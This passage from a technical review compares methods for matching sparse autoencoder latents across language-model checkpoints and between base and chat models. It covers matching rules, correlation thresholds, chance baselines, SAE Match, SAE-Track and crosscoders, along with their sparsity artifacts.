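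One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and maximises the sum of the correlations. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every possible pairing, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of latents. In Li and colleagues' networks, the two methods gave the same partner for most neurons with a high correlation. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because networks use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one of the six ends up with an almost unrelated partner.

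Maximising the sum can also separate the strongest pair. Take two early latents and two late ones with these correlations:

| | Late latent C | Late latent D |
|---|---|---|
| Early latent A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Early latent B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both A and B with C. One-to-one matching can pair A–C and B–D, for a total correlation of 1.0, or A–D and B–C, for a total of 1.4. The second option has the higher total, so it is used, and A is not matched with its closest counterpart, C. With a threshold of 0.5, all four latents count as kept. A greedy rule that takes the strongest pair first would match A with C, and B would count as lost and D as new. The correlations are the same in each case, so a count of new features means little without the assignment rule.

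Another weakness of best match is that a network can score as similar to very different networks if it has enough units. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with three small networks. X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons, which are copies of those in X and Y. The average best match is 0 from X to Y, but 1 from either X or Y to Z. For checkpoints, best-match correlations may therefore rise simply because the later dictionary has more live latents.

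Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, which allows fractional pairings. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the numbers of live latents. The score is

$$s(A, B) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{M_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{M_B} .$$

This is an optimal transport problem, which they explain with warehouses. Each early latent is a warehouse that must ship out $1/M_A$ units of material, each late latent must receive $1/M_B$ units, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. The best plan maximises the total correlation. If the two sets are the same size, the optimum is a one-to-one matching and the score is the average correlation of its pairs. If the sizes differ, some shipments have to be split. In the example with X and Z, half of the material from X has to go to neurons in Z that X doesn't have, so the score is 0.5 if all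 six neurons in Z are uncorrelated.

The score is the same in both directions. A related distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first checkpoint to the last cannot exceed the sum of the steps between them. Soft matching is better for summarising overall similarity than for listing matched features, because every late latent must receive its full share of weight from early latents, even if it is completely new. To label features, one still has to check whether $r_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold for the pairs with large transport weights.

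With any of these rules, the search can cover one layer or many, which matters when features move between layers. Wang and colleagues searched all 24 layers of Mamba for each Pythia latent's partner and found most partners at about the same relative depth. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) instead uses soft matching to pair layers with layers and neurons with neurons at the same time.

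### What a threshold of 0.5 demands

Suppose two latents are either on or off, each fires on a share $p$ of the inputs, and a fraction $q$ of each latent's firings coincide with the other's. Both fire together on a share $qp$ of the inputs. Their covariance is $qp - p^2$ and each has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$r = \frac{qp - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{q - p}{1 - p} .$$

At $p = 1\%$, a correlation of 0.5 requires $q = 0.505$, so the two latents must share about half their firings. On 20,000 positions, each latent would fire 200 times, and 101 of those firings would be shared. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but nearly half of the inputs that activate one latent still don't activate the other.

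A change in how often a feature fires also lowers the correlation. If the late latent fires only on inputs that activated the early one, but on just a quarter of them, the correlation is again about 0.5. A feature that narrows a little further than this counts as lost, with a new one in its place, although the late latent never fires outside the old one's territory. (A latent that splits into several narrower ones produces the same pattern.)

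Stecher and colleagues match the latents of each checkpoint with those of the next, accept pairs with a Pearson correlation of at least 0.5, and link the pairs into lineages. Changes can accumulate along a lineage. Suppose a latent shares just over half of its firings with its match at the next checkpoint, and that match shares mostly its other firings with a third latent. Both pairs pass the threshold, but the first and third latents may have almost no firings in common. A lineage is therefore weaker evidence of a stable feature than a direct comparison of its first and last latents. Stecher and colleagues also compared early and final profiles directly and found high correlations.

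A fixed threshold also affects simple and complex features differently. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that a higher correlation didn't always mean a closer match in meaning, because the correlation also depended on the feature's complexity. To cancel out this effect, they compared each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in a second Pythia trained from a different random start. For more than 60% of latents, the two values differed by less than 0.05.

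Järve and colleagues set each latent's threshold at half its highest similarity to any other checkpoint and layer. This suits their purpose of tracing where a feature is easiest to detect, but it can't establish that the feature exists elsewhere, because the closest match passes whenever its similarity is above zero.

| Study | Units and probe set | Correlation | Assignment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
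| Li and colleagues | Neurons, ImageNet validation images | Pearson | Best match and one-to-one | 0.5, for counting unmatched neurons |
| Wang and colleagues | Latents, 1 million tokens | Pearson | Best match in any layer | None; they compare distributions |
| Stecher and colleagues | Latents, 20,000 text positions | Pearson | One-to-one | 0.5 |
| Järve and colleagues | Latents, up to 50,000 images | Spearman | Best match | Half of the latent's highest similarity elsewhere |

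### What unrelated latents score

Taking the maximum over many candidates raises the score even when nothing matches. For two unrelated profiles with roughly Gaussian values, the correlation over $N$ independent inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The largest of $M$ such correlations is therefore about

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{N}} .$$

With 960 candidates, this is 0.017 for 50,000 inputs and 0.07 for 2,700. A threshold of 0.5 is far above both, so chance doesn't seem to be a problem.

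The formula fails for sparse profiles, because a few shared firings can produce a large correlation. With 20,000 inputs and latents that each fire on five of them at random, a given pair has about a 1 in 800 chance of sharing a firing. Among 1,000 candidates, one or two will probably share a firing with the target latent, each giving a correlation of about 0.2, whereas the formula predicts 0.03. If the latents fire only twice each, a single shared firing gives a correlation of 0.5, and about two of every 10,000 candidates will have one. This is the main argument for a strict rule on dead latents, even though such a rule also discards rare features. Text makes the problem worse, since neighbouring positions are not independent and the effective number of inputs is smaller than $N$.

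A shuffled baseline estimates how much correlation the matching procedure would find by chance. It leaves the early checkpoint's profiles as they are, shuffles the late checkpoint's inputs so that each activation is paired with the wrong input, and repeats the whole matching procedure, including taking the maximum. Every latent keeps its firing rate and distribution of activations, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. Shuffling whole documents keeps neighbouring positions together. Rare latents reach higher correlations by chance, so it is better to compare each latent with shuffled results for latents that fire about as often.

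Wang and colleagues used a different baseline, matching Pythia's latents to those of an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the average best correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. For their 590,000 candidates and 1 million tokens, the Gaussian formula gives 0.005. The baseline is probably this much higher because the latents are sparse and because a random SAE still receives real activations, so its latents respond to real properties of the text. This makes a random SAE a stricter baseline than shuffling, which removes any relationship between the two sets of profiles. A match that beats the shuffled baseline but not the random SAE may only show that both latents respond to something as common as a particular word.

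They also estimated how high the correlations could reasonably go. Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model from different random starts had an average best correlation of 0.81. For two Pythia models with different random starts, it was 0.73. The average of 0.68 between Pythia and Mamba is only slightly lower, so the change of architecture seems to have had less effect than the randomness in training the SAEs and the models.

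### Scoring the matched latents

Feature matching can also be combined with similarity scores. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first match latents by their profiles, then use similarity scores to test whether the matched latents have the same arrangement in both models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should also be close in the other.

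They pair each latent in one SAE with its best match in the other by Pearson correlation, usually over 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. They then discard pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs whose strongest activations have no token in common, and pairs in which several latents share one partner. They also discard latents that activate strongly on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, arguing that a full stop can carry information about many things. In the main experiments, 10% to 30% of the pairs remain.

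Finally, they put the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two matrices, with matched latents in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA between the matrices. The rows are features, whereas in an ordinary comparison they are inputs. SVCCA therefore measures how well a linear map can align the two sets of directions, and RSA tests whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

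| Models compared | Pairs kept | SVCCA (random pairing) | RSA (random pairing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B before and after instruction tuning, layer 12 | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.20 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | not given |

The figures in brackets are averages over random pairings of the same latents, which serve as the main control. Apart from the first layer of each model, nearly all the layer pairs in the Pythia and Gemma 1–Gemma 2 comparisons scored clearly above this control, as did most groups of latents on a single theme. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 matched latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. One exception was a group of 21 latents for countries in two Gemma models, whose score of 0.39 was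 not significantly above the random average of 0.17.

Random pairing is a weak control, because beating it shows only that the matching carries some information about the directions. A linear map can align much of the two spaces, but the low RSA values mean that the distances between individual latents agree only weakly. Some of this weak agreement may be due to high dimensionality. In a high-dimensional space, most directions are nearly perpendicular, so all distances are about the same and RSA has only small differences to rank.

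Other controls vary the SAEs and the probe text:

- Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with randomised weights. The scores were very low and only 1% of pairs survived the filters, so the similarity doesn't come from the text alone. SAEs they trained themselves kept only 2% to 4% of pairs in other comparisons too, which makes the 1% less striking.
- Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from different random starts had an average SVCCA of 0.38 at the same layer. On a tiny one-layer model, the same test gave 0.94.
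- Changing the number of latents had no consistent effect, but SAEs trained on different text agreed at some layers and hardly at all at others.
- Using a different probe text, or three times as many tokens, changed the results little, apart from one outlying layer.

The filters also affect the score. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing pairs with shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. On the one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer pairs. Latents can fire on the same inputs in two models and still be arranged quite differently. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 between their activation profiles but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

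The comparison of Gemma before and after instruction tuning is the closest to an audit of a fine-tuned model. Its SVCCA of 0.84 covers only the half of the pairs that passed the filters. A feature that fine-tuning added has no true partner in the original model, so the filters should remove it before the score is computed, and an auditor would have to look for it among the discarded latents.

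## Matching by weights and sharing one dictionary across checkpoints

Correlating activation profiles requires a separately trained SAE for each checkpoint and a probe set that activates the features of interest. Four other methods each avoid at least one of these requirements.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by weights | Two trained SAEs, without any probe inputs | A one-to-one pairing of their latents |
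| Fixed dictionary | One SAE and the activations of another checkpoint | The activation of each latent at both checkpoints |
| Continued training | The activations of a series of checkpoints, one after another | A series of SAEs in which each latent keeps its index |
| Crosscoder | The activations of all the checkpoints together | One dictionary, with a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint |

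### Comparing the weights of two SAEs

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed a method called SAE Match for following latents from one layer of a language model to the next. Let $u_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ in one layer's SAE and $v_j$ the direction of latent $j$ in the other's, where both SAEs have the same number of latents. The method looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance:

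$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert u_i - v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2 = \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \lVert v_j \rVert^2 - 2\,u_i^{\top} v_j .$$

The squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing, so the best pairing has the largest sum of dot products. The Hungarian algorithm can find it, as it does for activation profiles, using dot products instead of correlations. The full method also compares encoder weights. Decoder directions alone worked about as well, but encoder weights alone gave poor matches.

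The SAEs in these experiments use JumpReLU, an activation function that keeps a latent's value if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. In Gemma 2 2B, activation vectors get longer from layer to layer. The thresholds rise with them, but the decoder directions stay about the same length and so don't reflect the change in scale. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold each threshold into the weights:

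$$W'_{\mathrm{enc},i} = \frac{W_{\mathrm{enc},i}}{\theta_i}, \qquad b'_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad W'_{\mathrm{dec},i} = \theta_i\, W_{\mathrm{dec},i}, \qquad \theta'_i = 1 .$$

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2, a decoder direction of length 1 and an activation of 6 on some input. After folding, its activation is 3 and its direction has length 2, so it still adds a vector of length 6. The folded direction is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires. If two latents have the same direction of length 1 but thresholds of 2 and 10, their directions are 8 apart after folding, so folding makes latents that operate on a similar scale more likely to be matched.

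The researchers tested the method on published SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. A language model judged whether short descriptions of the matched latents, written by another language model, meant the same thing. Folding produced more pairs with the same meaning, and closer pairs were more likely to match in meaning. Starting from layer 10 or later, the similarity faded gradually over about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

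Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the SAEs for the failure in early layers. The average number of active latents per token falls from 141 in layer 2 to 59 in layer 3, then rises to 125 in layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity across layers, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer's activations better. A failed match can therefore come from the SAEs' settings rather than a change in the network.

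They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations with one layer's SAE, reordered the latents according to the pairing, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But passing on the first SAE's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well, so the result may mostly reflect how little one layer changes the residual stream.

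SAE Match depends on the two SAEs sharing coordinates, as they do when their layers write to the same residual stream. Decoder directions moved so far in Stecher and colleagues' Pythia checkpoints that matching by weights would fail between step 1,000 and the end of training. It is more promising for comparing checkpoints before and after a short round of fine-tuning. The method also gives every latent a partner, even latents for entirely new features. A distance cutoff can remove bad pairs, but typical distances differ between pairs of layers, so one cutoff won't suit them all.

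Matching by weights can help an auditor track latents for rare behaviours. Such a latent might never fire on a probe set, which makes it impossible to match by its activation profile, but its weights are always available. The SAE must still have learned the latent from its training text, and a match by direction could miss a change in what triggers the feature.

### Reading every checkpoint with one dictionary

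Training one SAE and applying it to both checkpoints takes the least compute. Latent 300, for example, is then the same latent in both, so no matching is needed. The study of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks used this method.

The difficulty is that a weak response may only mean that the feature has turned. Suppose a feature has strength $s$, and the latent reads it perfectly at the early checkpoint and fires when the reading exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If later training turns the feature's direction by an angle $\varphi$, the reading becomes

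$$s \cos\varphi .$$

Suppose $s = 3$ and $\theta = 2$. If the feature's direction turns by 45 degrees, the reading drops to 2.1 and the latent still fires. If it turns by 60 degrees, the reading drops to 1.5 and the latent does not fire. The reading is also 1.5 if the direction stays the same but the feature loses half its strength. After a 90-degree turn, the reading is 0, the same as if the feature had disappeared.

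Linear regression can distinguish these cases by predicting the latent's early activation profile from the late checkpoint's activations. If the prediction is good on held-out inputs, the late network still represents the feature, but its direction has moved. If the prediction is poor, the late network no longer represents the feature linearly. This test needs enough inputs on which the latent originally fired.

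Changes in scale cause a different error. If all activations become 20% longer, many latents take higher values and some cross their thresholds, although no feature has changed relative to the others. Rescaling the late activations to the same typical length as the early ones removes this effect.

A fixed dictionary also has no latent for a feature that didn't exist when the SAE was trained. Such a feature either activates a mixture of existing latents or ends up in the reconstruction error. An auditor who only looks at which latents changed could miss it, so it helps to check the inputs where the error grew most. An SAE trained on the late checkpoint has no latent for a feature that disappeared before that checkpoint, so using both SAEs covers more features than either alone.

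### Continuing one SAE through training

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) let the dictionary change along with the network. Their method, SAE-Track, trains the first SAE from random weights, then initializes each later checkpoint's SAE with the trained weights of the previous one. Latent 300 at one checkpoint is therefore a slightly adjusted version of latent 300 at the previous checkpoint.

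One run on Pythia-410M used every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about every fifth one after that. The first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The nearly 60 SAEs used about 1.1 billion tokens in total, compared with about 17 billion if each had used 300 million. The SAE for the final checkpoint had similar reconstruction error and sparsity to one trained on that checkpoint in the usual way.

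The justification for the method is that activations change little in one training step. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, and moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activations by at most $L\delta$, then a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \leq \eta L G .$$

This bound applies to a single training step. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and using every fifth one widens the gap to 5,000 steps and makes the bound on the change between two SAEs 5,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make latents harder to track.

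They found three kinds of history by reading the texts that activated each latent most strongly. Some latents responded to one token throughout. Others began with noisy activations and settled on a single token or concept. The rest shifted from one meaning to another. Decoder directions often kept drifting after the meaning had settled, which is another reason not to assume that a feature has changed because its direction has.

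This method can reveal how a feature's meaning narrows across checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, one latent in their results fires on the word "firm" in any sense, including a firm threat and a landscape design firm. By the end, its strongest activations are all for companies. Profile matching could mistake this change for the loss of one feature and the appearance of another.

The method's weakness is that a latent can keep its index without representing the same feature. When latent 300 changes meaning, the network's feature may have changed, or the SAE may have dropped one feature and reused its latent for another. Xu and colleagues list several causes of such switches, including features merging and the fact that an SAE can learn different features from the many possible ones. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics and don't claim that it strictly tracks individual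 features. Conversely, each later SAE gets only a short round of training, so a latent might keep its old direction only because training stopped before it moved.

To test whether their results depended on the order of training, the researchers started from the final SAE and worked backwards. The overall trends were the same. This supports their conclusions about features in general, but doesn't establish that the forward and backward runs assign the same history to a given latent. In one small GPT-2 model, tracking failed early in training because nearly all activation vectors temporarily pointed in the same direction. It was stable again afterwards.

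### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns from all the checkpoints at once. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024 for comparing layers and models. For an input $x$, let $a^c(x)$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder computes a single list of latent activations and uses it to reconstruct every checkpoint:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^c(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^c_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

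Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU or JumpReLU. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\, \lVert W^c_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\big),$$

where $W^c_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, $\Omega$ leaves its argument unchanged, and researchers call this an L1 penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise make the activations tiny and the directions huge without changing the reconstruction.

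Suppose a feature first forms at step 1,000. Its latent has one activation per input, shared by all checkpoints. Adding its decoder vector for step 0 would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The length of the decoder vector at each checkpoint, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates when the feature exists, and the angle between the vectors for two checkpoints shows how far the feature has turned. *Learning to Read Out* uses a crosscoder to avoid the errors of matching separately trained SAEs.

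Because each crosscoder latent has a single activation shared by all checkpoints, it can't fire on every sense of "firm" at first and only on companies later. The crosscoder needs at least two latents to represent that change, one that fades and one that grows. It can therefore show one feature being lost and another gained where SAE-Track records one feature changing its meaning.

### Crosscoders on pre-training checkpoints

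In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 latents. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with similar sparsity.

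Most latents had one of two histories. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. A fixed dictionary or a match by weights is therefore much safer for comparing checkpoints after step 1,000 than for comparing one from before it with one from after.

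Most of the latents that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, where a latent counts as present if its decoder norm is above 0.3. This percentage can understate how much of training a latent lasted for, because the checkpoints are concentrated early. A latent that emerges at step 2,000 and lasts until the end is present at only 20 of the 32 checkpoints, or 62.5%. But the method may also favour lasting features, because the dictionary's size is limited and a latent that helps to reconstruct 20 checkpoints reduces the loss more than one that helps to reconstruct two.

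More complex features tended to emerge later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent peaked. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

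Ge and colleagues considered two ways a crosscoder could misalign features. If it put unrelated features in one latent, each would add noise whenever the other was active, and the latent would be hard to interpret. They found no sign of this in their interpretability evaluation. If it split one feature across several latents, it would waste capacity. They occasionally saw such splitting among latents that fire often and have slightly different activation patterns.

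In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder and chose them by looking for sudden changes. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, so they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The first two are at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of the model's training data.

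Instead of relying on decoder norms, they measured how much each latent contributed to the task. The indirect effect of a latent at checkpoint $c$, written $\mathrm{IE}^c_i$, is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when the latent's activation is set to zero. They approximated it with gradients and then computed each checkpoint's share:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}^{c}_i = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}^{c}_i \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \mathrm{IE}^{c'}_i \rvert} .$$

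| What the latent responds to in Pythia-1B | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on latents for particular word pieces early in training, and more on latents for grammatical categories later. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens had about the same accuracy and shared many of their most important latents, but others belonged almost entirely to one checkpoint. The features the model used for the task therefore kept changing after it was already performing well.

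They found a related pattern in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion training tokens, it had a latent for the main verb that responded only to English. Some later latents covered several languages, such as one for prepositions that follow adjectives. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the overlap between the most important latents for different languages increased, especially among languages in Latin script, even though accuracy had levelled off.

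The shares have two limitations. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks like a stable feature. The shares also depend on the decoder directions. If the crosscoder has shrunk a latent's direction to zero at one checkpoint, switching the latent off there changes nothing, and its share there is zero even if the network represents the feature. So a latent with 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint could be a new feature or an artifact of the sparsity penalty.

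### How the penalty makes shared features look new

This second possibility is a known problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version. The usual way to find latents specific to the chat model is to compare the decoder norms $n_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{chat}}$:

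$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\mathrm{chat}} - n_{\mathrm{base}}}{\max(n_{\mathrm{chat}},\, n_{\mathrm{base}})}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means equal norms, and researchers call a latent "chat-only" if the value is at least 0.9. Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 penalty can push a shared feature into that range.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes the feature from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a latent fires with activation 1, and the feature's true contribution to the base model has length $\alpha$. If the decoder norm is $t$, the loss for the base model is $(\alpha - t)^2 + \lambda t$, which is smallest at

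$$t = \max\left(0,\; \alpha - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty reduces every norm by 1. A feature with length 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model gets norms of 0 and 2 instead, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the feature looks completely new. With the true lengths, $\Delta$ would be 0.83. The base model's share of the feature becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

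The same calculation suggests that the penalty could distort estimates of when features emerge in pre-training. If a feature grows gradually, its norm could stay at zero until its contribution outweighs the penalty, making it seem to emerge later and more suddenly than it did. Ge and colleagues use a different penalty, so the size of this effect in their results is unknown.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the base model's version of a feature goes to a different latent. A shared latent with norms of 1 and 1 adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the L1 penalty each time it fires with activation 1. Two separate latents, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1, also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with one latent for each model and identical directions.

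To detect both problems, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes the activations $f_j$ and chat direction $d_j$ of a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations $h$:

$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}}_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\top} h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{\lVert d_j \rVert^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2} .$$

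They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They repeat the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error to detect shrinkage, and on the reconstruction to detect decoupling.

An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. An auditor examining them would have spent most of the time on features that the original model already had. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to isolate features unique to certain tasks in models trained on one task after another, so its crosscoder is open to the same error.

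To reduce shrinkage and decoupling, Minder and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)(n_{\mathrm{base}} + n_{\mathrm{chat}})$ and sets the rest to zero. Removing the direct penalty on the norms reduces shrinkage. Splitting a feature now uses two of the $nk$ places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

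The researchers also checked whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. The figures below are for the first nine tokens of each response, where the two models differ most.

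| Latents added to the base activations | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 78% |
| BatchTopK, half with the highest $\Delta$ | 50% |
| BatchTopK, half with the lowest $\Delta$ | 6% |

Both halves come from the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$. With the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than those with the lowest. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had learned important latents, but they couldn't be identified from its norms.

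Adding all the latents closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. So a list of chat-specific latents is incomplete, even without the artefacts.

The choice of training text also matters. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* replaced Gemma's official template with plain labels because the template often disrupts the base model. This makes the comparison fairer to the base model, but the crosscoder's training data then lacks the tokens on which many of the chat model's distinctive latents fire.

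Minder and colleagues note that even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Each latent has a single activation shared by both models, so if fine-tuning makes an existing refusal feature respond to an additional topic, the new cases may need their own latent, which looks chat-only. They also suggest trying Latent Scaling with other kinds of dictionary. With an ordinary SAE, it would have the same weakness as a fixed dictionary, since it tests for the feature only along the chat model's direction.

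Crosscoders also give more weight to the model with larger activations, because larger activations produce larger squared errors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama and Qwen models using BatchTopK, and first rescales both sets of activations to a common typical length so that both models contribute equally to training. Checkpoints from one run may need the same rescaling.

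### Massive activations

Dropping the penalty on size may have its own drawback. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ordinary SAEs on ten language models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at only a few positions in the text. In the middle layers of these models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component. The same kind of imbalance lets one component dominate CKA.

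Sparsity alone doesn't determine how an SAE represents such a component. Suppose the activation is $(10, 0)$, with the dominant component along the first axis. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with an activation of 8.33, reconstruct it just as well, because their second coordinates cancel. If $k$ is large enough for both latents to be active, TopK doesn't favor the first solution. An L1 penalty does, because the total activation is 10 in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

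SAEs trained from different random starts therefore build the dominant component from different latents. Deleting one of the pair above leaves a large uncancelled value in the second coordinate, so these arbitrary latents also look very important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same activations. The table gives the share of the 50 most important latents that had a counterpart, for three of the models and three ways of enforcing sparsity.

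| Model | Variance in the first component | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 14% | 12% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 72.5% | 76% | 97% |

The L1 penalty that produces false chat-only latents thus makes the most important latents much more reproducible. Delisle and Tan tested this directly by adding a small activation penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The share of top latents with a counterpart rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

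These experiments used SAEs, so extending their results to crosscoders is an inference. The concern is smaller for Gemma 2 2B, where Minder and colleagues tested their remedy, than for the Pythia models that researchers use to study training. Switching to BatchTopK for Pythia checkpoints might avoid falsely identifying latents as new, but the list of important latents might then change with the random initialization. Adding a small L1 penalty might fix this, or it might bring shrinkage back.

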